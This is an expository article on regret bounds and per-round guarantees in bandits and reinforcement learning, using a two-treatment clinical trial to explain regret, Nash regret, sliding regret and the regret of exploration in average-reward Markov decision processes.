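# Regret bounds and per-round guarantees for agents that act while they learn

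## How an agent that learns while acting is scored

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes a numerical reward, and uses what it has seen so far to choose its next action. In the online version, there is no separate training period, so the actions the agent takes to gather information also have real consequences. A website choosing which headline to show faces this problem, as does a doctor choosing between two drugs when nobody yet knows which is better.

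Theorists rate agents that learn while acting by proving guarantees, which limit how far an agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour. Most guarantees limit a total, such as the reward the agent loses over its whole run (its *regret*). A few limit how badly the agent may act in any single round. Both kinds rest on the same basic ideas, which are easiest to understand in the bandit, the simplest learning problem.

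### Two treatments and a million patients

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines (one-armed bandits) that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard model. In each round, the agent picks one of K possible actions, called *arms*, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 drawn from that arm's probability distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the agent. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it picked. So an agent that always picks the arm with the best record (exploitation) may never discover a better one, while an agent that keeps trying the others (exploration) loses reward to gain information.

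Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and μ\* for the highest of these means. The *gap* of arm a is

Δ(a) = μ\* − μ(a),

the reward the agent gives up, on average, by pulling a once instead of the best arm. The gap depends only on means. A patient can fail to recover on the better drug, or recover on the worse one, and neither piece of luck changes it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent's losses through mean rewards for this reason: the noise drops out, and a loss can never be negative.

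Medical trials were the original application of bandits, and one serves as the running example here. Treatment A cures 70 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 50 per cent. If a cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the means are 0.7 and 0.5, and the gap of B is 0.2. A million patients arrive one at a time, and the agent gives each one A or B and learns the outcome before the next arrives. At the start it does not know which treatment is better, or by how much. Giving everyone A would cure about 700,000 people and giving everyone B about 500,000, and a learning agent can expect to cure a number in between.

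Many theorems specify only how fast a bound grows or shrinks with the number of rounds, not its constant factors. The bounds in this example therefore use illustrative constants. They show the scale of an effect but do not predict what a particular algorithm would do.

The example also simplifies what happens in a hospital. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, starts from the same simplified model, in which each treatment either succeeds or fails and the result is known before the next patient arrives. In practice, an outcome such as five-year survival takes five years to observe. The model further assumes that patients are independent draws from one unchanging population, which Slivkins describes as idealised.

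### Tasks with several steps

In many problems, unlike in a bandit, an agent's choice affects the situations it faces later. The usual model for these problems is the episodic *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a finite set of *states* (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions, and a *horizon* H, the number of steps in an episode. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the step. After H steps the episode ends and a new one begins. Each episode counts as one round.

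A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state and step an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. The *value* of a policy π from a starting state s is the total reward it can expect over the episode:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | start in s, follow π ].

At least one policy attains the highest possible value, V\*, from every state. The gap of a policy π is V\* − V^π, which lies between 0 and H. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) averages the gap over the possible starting states, while Chen and colleagues use the starting state that actually came up. With one state and one step, the problem reduces to a bandit.

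The gap has to be defined for the whole policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a treatment takes two visits and every patient arrives unwell. At the first visit, the doctor can prescribe a painkiller, which gives relief worth 0.6 and leaves 30 per cent of patients stable by the second visit, or a slower drug, which gives relief worth 0.4 and leaves 80 per cent stable. At the second visit, a stable patient counts as 1 and an unwell one as 0, whatever the doctor does then. Starting with the painkiller has value 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and starting with the slower drug has value 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. The painkiller policy therefore has a gap of 0.3, even though its immediate reward is higher.

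### The gap of the rule and the gap of the draw

Many agents randomise, so "the gap in this round" can mean two things. An agent might give treatment B, which is worse than treatment A by 0.2, with probability 0.01 and give A otherwise. Its *policy gap* is the gap of the randomised rule, which is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 in every round. Its *realised gap* is the gap of the treatment drawn, which is 0 for about 99 patients in 100 and 0.2 for the other one.

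If the agent followed this rule for all million patients, its policy gap would never exceed 0.002, but about 10,000 people would still get the worse treatment. A limit on the policy gap is therefore not a guarantee about the treatment each patient receives.

Researchers score different quantities. For bandits, *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Boone, 2023) and *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) use the arm the agent pulled. For episodic tasks, Liu and colleagues use the gap of the policy, as Dann and colleagues do. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games, which include bandits as a special case, and scores the randomised strategy rather than the action sampled from it.

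*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) averages over even more. The reward it assigns to the t-th patient is an expectation over everything that might have happened in earlier rounds and over the agent's own randomisation. An agent can therefore have low regret by this measure and still follow a bad policy in the one run a hospital gets.

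### Confidence intervals and two ways of using them

The agent's evidence about an arm is the average reward it has seen from that arm, and an average over a handful of patients can mislead badly. A *confidence interval* is a range around the average that contains the true mean with a stated probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies one: after n independent observations, the true mean lies within

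√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the average with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 this half-width is about 0.14 after 100 patients and 0.07 after 400. Halving the uncertainty takes four times the data.

A learning agent needs a stronger guarantee because it uses its confidence intervals after every round and its choices determine how many observations each arm gets. In an example from Slivkins, an agent pulls an arm in rounds 1 and 2, pulls it again in round 3 only if both rewards were 0, and then never returns to it. If the arm has three observations, the first two must be 0, so the three are not an independent sample.

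The usual fix is to imagine each arm's rewards written in advance on a tape, with the j-th pull revealing the j-th cell. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first j cells for each fixed j, and the failure probabilities can then be added over all j and all arms. With a half-width of √(2 ln T / n), every interval for every arm holds in all T rounds together with probability at least 1 − 2/T², provided there are fewer arms than rounds. These intervals are wider: for a million rounds, the half-width after 400 patients is about 0.26 instead of 0.07.

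Two families of algorithm use these intervals to choose an arm. An *optimistic* algorithm pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. That end can be high because the arm has given high rewards or because the agent has rarely tried it, and either is a reason to pull it. The best-known example is UCB (upper confidence bound).

An *elimination* algorithm pulls each surviving arm in turn and permanently drops an arm once the upper end of its confidence interval falls below the lower end of another arm's. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) develops such algorithms for both bandits and tasks with many states.

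### "In expectation" and "with probability at least 1 − δ"

A *run* is the whole sequence of a million patients. Rewards are random and the agent may randomise too, so the same agent facing the same two treatments can do well in one run and badly in another. A guarantee *in expectation* limits the average over all possible runs. A guarantee *with probability at least 1 − δ* limits what happens in all runs except a fraction δ of them, and places no limit on those exceptions. Dann and colleagues describe this difference, for regret, as one between the mean of a distribution and a quantile.

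Two artificial agents show the difference. In one run out of a hundred, agent X gives treatment B to all million patients, and in the other ninety-nine it gives everyone A. The bad run loses about 200,000 cures, so X's expected loss is 2,000. Agent Y loses 2,000 cures in every run. A guarantee in expectation is the same for both agents. A guarantee with δ = 0.01 is stronger for X than for Y, because X's catastrophic runs are exactly the 1% that the guarantee excludes.

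Choosing δ = 0.001 would expose X. A δ this small is often practical, because high-probability bounds typically depend on δ only through ln(1/δ), which doubles when δ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

It also matters whether the probability covers each round separately or all rounds jointly. If each round meets some limit with probability 0.99, every run of a million rounds may contain around 10,000 breaches. If the probability that all rounds meet the limit is 0.99, 99 runs in 100 contain no breach. The uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee of Liu and colleagues takes the joint form. Boone gives a practical reason for looking inside individual runs, which is that real applications usually depend on performance over a single run.

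### Who receives the reward

Whether a total is the right score depends on who collects the rewards. One of Slivkins's examples is an investor who picks a stock every morning. The investor bears the loss from a bad day, even in the third year, but also keeps the gains from all the other days, so the sum is a fair summary of how the investor did.

In a drug trial, each round is a different patient, so someone who received the worse treatment in round 40,000 gains nothing from the agent's improvement in round 40,001. The same is true of website users, though the stakes are usually lower for them. Barman and colleagues model the trial by assigning the t-th reward to the t-th patient, and they point out that average welfare can be high even when the agent tests drugs carelessly on an initial group. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a starker example with two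 people. A policy that gives almost everything to the person with the slightly higher expected reward can score close to the optimum on average, while the other person gets next to nothing.

Much of the work on the timing of losses uses drug treatment as its motivating case, but the concerns differ. Dann and colleagues want to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. A sum of gaps cannot do that, since one round with a gap of 0.2 adds as much as a hundred rounds with a gap of 0.002. Boone is concerned with bunching, where several patients in a row get the drug that already has the worse record. He calls this unfair to them and notes that patients who knew the agent had just been giving out the bad drug could exploit this by waiting a little. Liu and colleagues want treatment to improve as trial data accumulate, which a very bad choice late in the trial would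 contradict.

In the opening rounds the agent has no data, so no rule can spare the first patients the risk of the worse treatment. Only an agent that already knew the answer could guarantee zero gap in every round. A reasonable requirement, which Slivkins describes in roughly these terms, is that the per-round gap has no spikes and has an upper bound that falls steadily over time as evidence comes in.

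Even this per-round limit is harder to achieve than low total regret. Hait and colleagues explain that low regret requires a good strategy in *most* rounds, whereas a per-round limit requires a reasonably good one in *every* round. The agent still has to explore, but without ever playing a very bad strategy.

People in medicine disagree about whether trial patients are owed any of this. The Belmont Report, the standard American statement of research ethics, separates research, which aims at general knowledge, from practice, which aims at treating the individual. Berry thinks this separation is outdated. In his view, treating patients well during a trial matters as much as treating well those who fall ill after it ends.

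Berry's objective, though, is the expected total number of successes across the whole population. Equal concern for every patient therefore does not by itself justify a per-round limit, since a sum already counts each cure equally, whenever it occurs. The stronger argument is based on what the agent could have known. Lack of data can explain why patient 9 gets the worse treatment, when only eight patients have been treated, but it is a much weaker justification for giving that treatment to patient 900,000, after 899,999 outcomes have been recorded.

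## What a regret bound permits

An agent's *regret* after T rounds is the sum of its gaps up to then,

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T,

where Δ_t is the gap in round t. In the running example, each patient who gets treatment B adds 0.2 and each patient who gets A adds nothing, so R(T) is the number of cures the agent's choices have cost on average. If the agent goes on giving B to a fixed share of patients, its regret grows in proportion to T. If it learns, its regret grows more slowly than that, and its *average regret*, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero.

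A regret bound states that R(T) is at most some function B(T). Most bounds have one of two shapes, and *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) gives standard examples of both. Bounds that grow like √T hold whatever the gaps are. Nobody can improve much on them, because every algorithm has regret above (1/20)√(KT) on some problem with K arms. Bounds that grow like the logarithm of T are much smaller in the long run, but their constants depend on the gaps. For UCB1, a standard version of UCB, the main term is the sum, over all the worse arms, of 8 ln T divided by the arm's gap. When a gap is tiny, this can be far larger than the √T bound.

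Some bounds hold only for a single horizon T, fixed in advance. An *anytime* bound holds for every T at once. The calculations below use 10√T as an anytime bound.

### The budget calculation

B(T) can be read as a budget of losses. Suppose an agent has made no errors in its first t rounds and then plays badly for L rounds in a row, each with gap g. At the end of the stretch its regret is gL, and the bound permits this whenever

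gL ≤ B(t + L).

With g = 0.2 and B(T) = 10√T, the longest permitted stretch solves 0.2L = 10√(t + L). Squaring gives L² = 2,500(t + L), and so

L = 1,250 + √(1,250² + 2,500t).

An agent that has been perfect up to round 10,000 may therefore give the worse treatment to about 6,400 patients in a row. If it has been perfect up to round 1,000,000, that number rises to about 51,300. The bound holds at every round of the stretch, because the total loss stays under the limit until the end.

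The logarithmic example is the main term of UCB1's bound, which is 40 ln T when the gap is 0.2. That bound limits expected regret, but the table uses 40 ln T as a limit on the regret of a single run so that the two shapes of bound can be compared.

| Perfect up to round | Longest bad stretch under 10√T | That stretch as a share of all rounds so far | Longest bad stretch under 40 ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
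| 10,000 | 6,400 | 39% | 1,880 |
| 100,000 | 17,100 | 15% | 2,310 |
| 1,000,000 | 51,300 | 4.9% | 2,760 |

Under either bound, the permitted stretch of worse choices gets longer as the run goes on but makes up a smaller share of it. Theorists say that such an agent learns because this share falls. The falling share does little for patient 1,000,001, who may be the first of 51,300 people to get the worse drug after a million recorded outcomes.

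A better theorem would not remove the problem. Besson and Kaufmann cite a classic result that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit problem has expected regret that grows at least logarithmically, so any bound on its expected regret has to keep growing. Even if the bound stopped growing at some constant C, it would only cap the number of bad rounds at C/g, and those rounds could still come at any time.

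The budget also does not determine how severe the errors are. The bound 10√T permits 10,000 lost cures by round 1,000,000. The agent can lose them by giving B to 50,000 patients, by giving about 14,300 patients a third treatment that cures nobody, or by following a rule with a gap of 0.01 for all million patients. Dann and colleagues illustrate this weakness by contrasting severe complications with minor side effects. They add that even an agent with an optimal regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

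### An agent that never stops making errors

Dann and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Take any bound B(k) on total regret after k rounds that grows without limit, however slowly, and a task in which some policy falls short of the best by ε. The agent follows the best policy, except that it follows the worse one for a single round each time the bound reaches another multiple of ε. It therefore errs in round k exactly when ⌊B(k)/ε⌋ differs from ⌊B(k−1)/ε⌋, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Each error adds ε to the regret, so the total never exceeds the bound. Because the bound grows without limit, the agent keeps making errors forever.

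With the bound 10√T and a gap of 0.2, this agent gives B to each of the first 625 patients. Around round 10,000 it gives B to every fourth patient, and around round 1,000,000 to every fortieth. It makes about 49,400 errors in the first million rounds. Under the logarithmic bound 40 ln T, the errors still continue forever but are much rarer, at about one patient in 5,000 around round 1,000,000.

The agent can make its errors in long runs. It could make no errors in the first 10,000 rounds, give B to the next 6,400 patients, make no more errors until round 1,000,000, and then give B to another 44,700 patients in a row.

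The theorem is about what follows from a regret bound, and one counterexample is enough to show that a limit on the number of errors does not follow. The counterexample is valid even though no one would build an agent that knows the best policy and departs from it on a schedule.

A less artificial example is the *doubling trick*, which researchers use routinely to adapt algorithms that require the horizon in advance. The agent runs the algorithm for a guessed number of rounds and, when these run out, restarts it with a guess twice as long. In the version that Besson and Kaufmann analyse, the agent discards everything it has learned at each restart. If the original algorithm's regret is at most c√T over a horizon of T, the bounds for the successive runs form a geometric series, and the total regret stays below about 3.41c√T (plus smaller terms). Such an agent might restart at round 524,288,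 discard half a million outcomes and go back to testing both treatments, and it would still have a regret bound of the best possible order.

A logarithmic bound is harder to keep with these restarts. The number of restarts is proportional to ln T, so if each adds about ln T to the regret, the total grows like (ln T)². But Besson and Kaufmann also show that a logarithmic bound survives if the restarts are spaced much further apart, with horizons that grow doubly exponentially. So neither kind of bound rules out an agent that repeatedly discards everything it has learned.

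### Putting the same losses in a different order

Regret is a sum of per-round losses, so their order doesn't affect the total. If 50,000 of the million patients get B, the regret at round 1,000,000 is 10,000, whether those patients came first, came last or were every twentieth to arrive. A bound for that one horizon therefore doesn't restrict when the losses occur.

An anytime bound must also hold at every earlier round. At round 50,000, the bound 10√T permits about 2,236 lost cures, or roughly 11,200 patients on B. This rules out an agent that gives B to its first 50,000 patients, but not one that gives B to its last 50,000.

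Postponing losses can never break an anytime bound. If the larger gap comes first in two neighbouring rounds, swapping them lowers the regret after the first of the two rounds and leaves the regret after every other round unchanged. Repeating such swaps puts the gaps in order from smallest to largest, and the rearranged run meets every anytime bound that the original run met. For a given set of gaps, an anytime bound is therefore easiest to meet when the agent gets steadily worse. This is the wrong order for a hospital, where a lack of data can excuse only the early errors.

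### Drawing a policy from the past

If an agent records the policy it uses in each of T rounds, picks one round uniformly at random, and adopts that round's policy, the expected gap of the adopted policy is the average of the recorded gaps, R(T)/T. A bound on regret therefore also bounds the expected gap of this single policy. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) states this for bandits, where the method recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls.

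The same step works for episodic tasks. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits it to Jin and colleagues and gives the general conversion. If regret after K episodes is at most f·K^(1−α), where f doesn't depend on K, then a policy picked at random from those K episodes has an expected gap to the optimal policy of order f·K^(−α). About (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes are therefore enough to bring the expected gap down to ε. For a √K bound, α is 1/2, so halving ε takes four times as many episodes.

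In the running example, the bound 10√T guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.01 for a policy drawn at random from the agent's record after a million patients. It gives no such guarantee for the agent's last policy. If the agent gave B to its last 50,000 patients, a random draw from its record picks A with probability 0.95. But its last policy was B, which has a gap of 0.2, so a hospital that adopted the agent's latest choice would give everyone the worse drug.

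The expected gap also gives only a weak high-probability guarantee. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that researchers who use this conversion usually wait until average regret falls below εδ, where ε is the tolerated gap and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean m has at most an m/ε chance of reaching ε, so a mean below εδ keeps that chance below δ. Being 99% sure of drawing A therefore requires the average regret to fall to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, which the bound 10√T guarantees only after 25 million patients.

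The simple conversion suggests a much earlier stopping time for a logarithmic bound, but the agent cannot calculate that time because the bound's constant depends on gaps it does not know. The agent has to decide from the data when to stop, and *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* shows that no algorithm can always stop that early.

### Low regret makes the final recommendation less reliable

Sometimes only the final choice matters. Bubeck and colleagues compare trials for a severe disease, where every patient in the trial bears the cost of a bad treatment, with tests of cosmetic creams, where what counts is the product that goes on sale. For the second kind of problem they use *simple regret*, the gap of the arm that the agent recommends after n rounds of testing. Losses during the tests do not count. (The term is not used consistently. Barman and colleagues apply it to the arm the agent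 pulls in round T, which Bubeck and colleagues call instantaneous regret.)

It would be natural to expect an agent with very low regret to make very good recommendations. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the relation runs the other way: the smaller the guaranteed regret, the larger the simple regret the agent may be left with. Suppose an agent's expected regret is at most a constant times some function b(n) on every problem with success-or-failure rewards. Then for any set of at least three arms with distinct success rates below 1, there is a way of labelling the arms for which the expected simple regret is at least

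(Δ/2) · exp(−D·b(n)),

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the problem. A survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), takes this as a sign that the two goals call for different algorithms.

The cause is a shortage of data on the arms that look bad. An agent with logarithmic regret pulls each worse arm only about ln n times, and a good arm can look worthless over so few pulls. If an arm succeeds 70% of the time, the chance that it fails m times in a row is 0.3^m. This chance shrinks exponentially in n when m is proportional to n, but only as a power of n when m is proportional to ln n. An agent that divides its pulls equally among the arms gets the exponential rate, but its regret grows in proportion to n.

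This result applies when the number of rounds, n, is large. When n is small or moderate, Bubeck and colleagues find, in theory and in simulations, that strategies designed for low regret can make better recommendations than testing every option equally often.

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, study the trade-off between low regret and finding the best arm in a fixed number of tests, T. Their example is a company with ten candidate vaccines and 1,000 tests, which wants to find the best vaccine and protect its volunteers. They prove that no algorithm can be optimal for both aims. An algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret picks the wrong arm with a probability of at least order 1/T, while the best identification methods reduce that probability exponentially in T. Their algorithm, a variant of UCB,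 has a setting that widens or narrows the confidence intervals, so the company can choose how much regret to accept for a more reliable answer.

### Nash regret

A different response is to keep a single total but to make very bad rounds count for more. Barman and colleagues do this by replacing the ordinary average of the rewards with the geometric mean. Write m_t for the reward that patient t can expect, averaged over possible runs. *Nash regret* is

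NR(T) = μ\* − (m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T)^(1/T).

The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary one, so Nash regret is always at least as large as average regret. The gap depends on how bad the worst rounds are. If 50,000 of a million patients get B, average regret is 0.010 and Nash regret is 0.012. If those 50,000 patients instead get a drug that cures one person in a thousand, average regret is 0.035 and Nash regret is 0.196.

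Ordinary UCB can have nearly the worst possible Nash regret. In a counterexample from Barman and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other has a mean reward of (2e)^(−T), which is practically zero. UCB pulls the bad arm at least ln T times, in the same rounds on almost every run, and each of these rounds multiplies the geometric mean by at most 1/e. The geometric mean is therefore at most 1/T, so Nash regret is at least 1 − 1/T.

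The remedy is to randomise at the start. When the agent picks one of k arms at random, each patient can expect at least μ\*/k, even if some arms are worthless. Barman and colleagues follow a random phase with a modified UCB rule. Their Nash regret is of order √(k ln T / T), within a logarithmic factor of the best possible average regret. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2025) shows that ordinary UCB also works after a random phase whose length depends on the data.

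A product, like a sum, is the same in any order, so a Nash regret guarantee can hold even when an algorithm returns to random choices late in a run. The anytime algorithm of Barman and colleagues uses a doubling trick, and except in rare cases each new window opens with another random phase, which lasts until one arm's total reward passes a threshold. With the constants in their proof, the window that starts at round 524,288 would assign roughly 140,000 patients to A or B at random, half of them to the worse drug. The Nash regret guarantee still holds, with one extra factor of ln T.

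Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects to averaging over possible runs because a trial happens only once, and instead takes the geometric mean of the true means of the arms pulled within a single run. This version is much stricter, since a single pull of an arm with mean zero makes the whole product zero and the regret as large as possible, however well the other rounds went. Ghosh therefore assumes that every arm's mean lies above some positive floor, which the agent need not know, and proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most on the order of √(k ln(kT/δ) / T), up to further logarithmic factors. Barman and colleagues had considered and rejected a closely related version because it no longer gives each patient an expected value of their own.

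Researchers have since generalised Nash regret to a family of measures based on the *p-mean*,

( (m₁^p + … + m_T^p) / T )^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, and letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean. A more negative p gives more weight to the worst rounds. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) shows that for p = −q, the best achievable regret is of order √(k^max(1,q) / T), up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms, the agent needs about a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same regret at q = 3 as at q = 1.

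In the limit as p goes to minus infinity, only the worst round counts. The first patient may get nothing better than a random pick, and no amount of later learning can raise that minimum. A standard that allows for ignorance in round 1 but not in round 900,000 must depend on the round number, and none of these means does.

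## Testing whether an algorithm bunches its bad rounds

Standard algorithms bunch their errors too, not just agents designed to err on a schedule. Boone ran two of them, UCB and *Thompson sampling*, on a bandit whose arms succeed 85 and 80 per cent of the time. Thompson sampling is a randomised algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw and uses the reward to update that arm's distribution.

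In a typical single run, UCB's regret rose in bursts. The algorithm kept to the better arm for a while and then pulled the worse one several times in a row. Thompson sampling's regret rose smoothly because its bad pulls were scattered. Both algorithms' expected regret grows only logarithmically, so this difference doesn't show up in the growth rate.

### Sliding regret

To measure bunching, Boone adds up the gaps in a window of w consecutive rounds and moves the window ever later in the run. The *sliding regret* is the worst total that keeps recurring, however late the window starts:

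SliReg(w) = lim sup (t → ∞) of Δ_{t+1} + … + Δ_{t+w}.

The gaps here are those of the arms actually pulled. With two arms of means μ₁ > μ₂ and a window of w rounds, the sliding regret lies between μ₁ − μ₂ (one bad pull in the window) and w(μ₁ − μ₂) (only bad pulls). This range holds for every algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds on every problem.

The lower end is above zero because such an algorithm can never stop trying an arm for good. Suppose an agent had some chance of permanently abandoning treatment B after a finite number of patients. If B were the better treatment, those patients could still have responded as badly, so the agent would still have some chance of abandoning it. It would then lose cures at a constant rate forever, and its expected regret would grow in proportion to the number of patients. So an agent with low expected regret on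 every problem keeps returning to the worse arm, and its realised gap cannot stay within any limit that falls to zero.

Boone proves that UCB has the worst possible sliding regret over windows of w rounds, w(μ₁ − μ₂). With probability 1, a run of UCB contains infinitely many windows of any given length in which every pull is bad. Thompson sampling has the best possible sliding regret, μ₁ − μ₂, so from some round on, no window of w rounds contains two bad pulls. The same is true of MED, which pulls each arm with a probability that shrinks exponentially as evidence against the arm accumulates.

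The proof for Thompson sampling depends on how often bad pulls fall close together. Late in a run, the chance of pulling the worse arm in round t is roughly 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so bad pulls never stop. A few more outcomes hardly change the chance of a bad pull, so the chance of two in the same short window is of order 1/t². Because the sum of 1/t² is finite, this happens only finitely often.

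### Why UCB pulls the worse arm again

UCB's score for an arm, its *index*, is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the version Boone analyses, the bonus after n pulls is √(2 ln t / n). In the running example, where A cures 70 per cent of patients and B cures 50 per cent, this version has given B to about 2 ln t / 0.2² patients by a late round t, or about 690 by round 1,000,000.

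Suppose the indices of A and B are almost equal and UCB gives B to the next patient. If the patient recovers, B's average rises by about 0.00072 and its bonus shrinks by about 0.00014. B's index rises overall while A's barely moves, so the following patient also gets B. If the patient does not recover, B's index falls by about 0.00087 and UCB goes back to A.

A bad stretch therefore works like a random walk that starts at zero, rises 0.4 for each cure, falls 0.6 for each failure, and stops when it returns to zero or below. This means UCB keeps giving B as long as the cure rate within the stretch stays above 60 per cent, the midpoint between the two true cure rates. The walk falls by 0.1 per patient on average, so every stretch ends. Half of the stretches end after one patient, the average length is about four, and about one in eleven lasts for ten patients or more. The chance that a stretch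 lasts more than 100 patients is below 2 per cent, because 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give more than 60 heads.

Boone's general bound is simpler and much looser. Late in the run, when UCB switches to the worse arm, the chance of at least w bad pulls in a row is at least μ₂^w. For ten patients on B this is about one in a thousand, because the bound includes only stretches in which everyone recovers. UCB can also stay on B after such a stretch ends. After 24 cures in a row, it would give B to the next ten patients even if none of them recovered.

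UCB is less dangerous in practice than the worst-case theorem suggests. The number of patients on B grows with the logarithm of the round number, so doubling it from its level at round 1,000,000 takes a trillion rounds. Very long bad stretches recur forever, but the waits between them become enormous. Boone compares these waits to the time a monkey at a typewriter would need to produce Shakespeare. In the running example, UCB's typical bad stretch is four patients, far fewer than the 51,300 that a regret bound of 10√T permits.

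### The average cost of leaving the best arm

A second measure, the *regret of exploration*, describes the typical stretch rather than the worst. It is the expected regret over the w rounds that begin when the agent switches from the best arm to a worse one, again taking the worst value that recurs in the long run. It cannot exceed the expected sliding regret, so for Thompson sampling and MED it is μ₁ − μ₂, or 0.2 in the running example. For UCB, Boone proves that it is at least (μ₁ − μ₂) times the expected length of the random walk, cut off at w. With A and B and a long window, this lower bound is about 0.8.

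Nobody has proved that UCB's true value matches this lower bound, but simulations suggest it does. Boone ran UCB 10,000 times on arms with means 0.9 and 0.8 and recorded the loss over the 100 rounds after each switch to the worse arm. He averaged the losses from switches that happened at about the same point in the run, and the averages settled fairly quickly near the predicted value. Anyone can run this test on another algorithm if the true means are known, as they are in a simulation.

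The theorems for UCB extend to most other *index policies* (algorithms that score each arm and pull the one with the highest score), including MOSS, UCB-V, KL-UCB and IMED. KL-UCB and IMED have the lowest possible expected regret in the long run, so an algorithm can be optimal in that sense and still bunch its bad rounds.

Randomising isn't enough to prevent bad rounds from bunching. In Boone's simulations, EXP3, a randomised algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily, fell between the smooth and the bumpy pattern, and his proofs don't cover EXP3. Thompson sampling avoids bunching because its chance of a bad pull stays small whatever happened in the last few rounds.

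Both measures are defined in the limit, so an agent could give B to its first million patients, switch to Thompson sampling, and still get the best possible score. Sliding regret over a short window also doesn't measure total loss. An agent that gives B to every hundredth patient forever has a sliding regret of 0.2 for a window of 100 rounds, the same as Thompson sampling. But it loses 2,000 cures per million patients, while UCB loses about 140 over its first million. A good sliding regret is therefore useful only alongside a bound on total regret.

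### Policies kept until a count doubles

Bunching is far more severe in *average-reward* Markov decision processes, where the agent acts indefinitely without being reset to a starting state and tries to maximize its long-run average reward per step. The leading algorithms choose a policy optimistically, follow it for a number of steps, and then compute a new one. Researchers call each of these periods an episode, although it has no fixed length. The term "phase" avoids confusion with ordinary episodes.

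KLUCRL is a typical example. It keeps a set of all the decision processes consistent with its data, and picks the policy with the highest average reward in any of them. The agent keeps this policy until a *doubling rule* ends the phase, which happens once it has used some action in some state as often during the phase as in the whole run before the phase began.

In a problem with a single state and two treatments, if 690 patients have already had B when the agent starts a phase with B, the next 690 patients also get B. Their outcomes make no difference, because the agent doesn't reconsider until the count has doubled. Each bad phase is therefore as long as all the earlier bad phases together.

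In *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes in Reinforcement Learning*, Boone and Gaujal (2023) introduced the regret of exploration to measure this. They showed that every algorithm of this type then in use had a *linear* regret of exploration, meaning that it grows in proportion to the length of the window. An agent that leaves an optimal policy late in the run therefore keeps losing reward at a steady rate, on average, throughout the window, however long the window is.

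Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, prove this for a wider class of rules. The regret of exploration is linear whenever a phase can end only after some visit count n has risen by at least f(n), where f(n) grows without limit. The theorem also requires that the policies not use actions with ever smaller probabilities. Slowing the growth of the phases is therefore not enough, since even a rule that required only ln n further visits would have linear regret of exploration. The theorem covers UCRL2, UCRL3, KLUCRL and several related algorithms.

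### The vanishing multiplicative rule

The 2023 paper also proposed a remedy, which was to end a phase once the current policy's optimistic value had fallen too far below the best one available. This made the regret of exploration logarithmic, but the proof covered only tasks with deterministic transitions, and the agent had to keep recalculating both values. The 2025 paper replaces this test with a simple count. A phase that began at step t_k ends when, for the action the policy prescribes in the current state,

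N_now > (1 + f(t_k)) · max(1, N_start).

N_start is the number of times the agent had used that action in that state at the start of the phase, and N_now is the number by the current step. The function f shrinks towards zero as t_k grows, which is why the rule is called the *vanishing multiplicative rule*. Setting f to 1 throughout gives the doubling rule.

In their simulations, Boone and Gaujal use f(t) = √(ln t / t). At step 1,000,000 this is about 0.0037, so a phase that starts with 690 earlier uses of B ends after three more patients instead of another 690. By step 100 million, one patient is enough to end a phase, because the number of uses of a bad action grows only logarithmically while f shrinks much faster.

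Frequent updates help because each new observation noticeably narrows the wide confidence interval of a rarely tried action, but hardly changes the interval of an action the agent uses most of the time. When the agent follows a bad policy, the intervals of the policy's rarely tried actions shrink and its optimistic value drops, so the agent replaces it at the next calculation. For a window of w steps, on the order of ln w new observations are enough for this shrinkage to outweigh the noise in the data.

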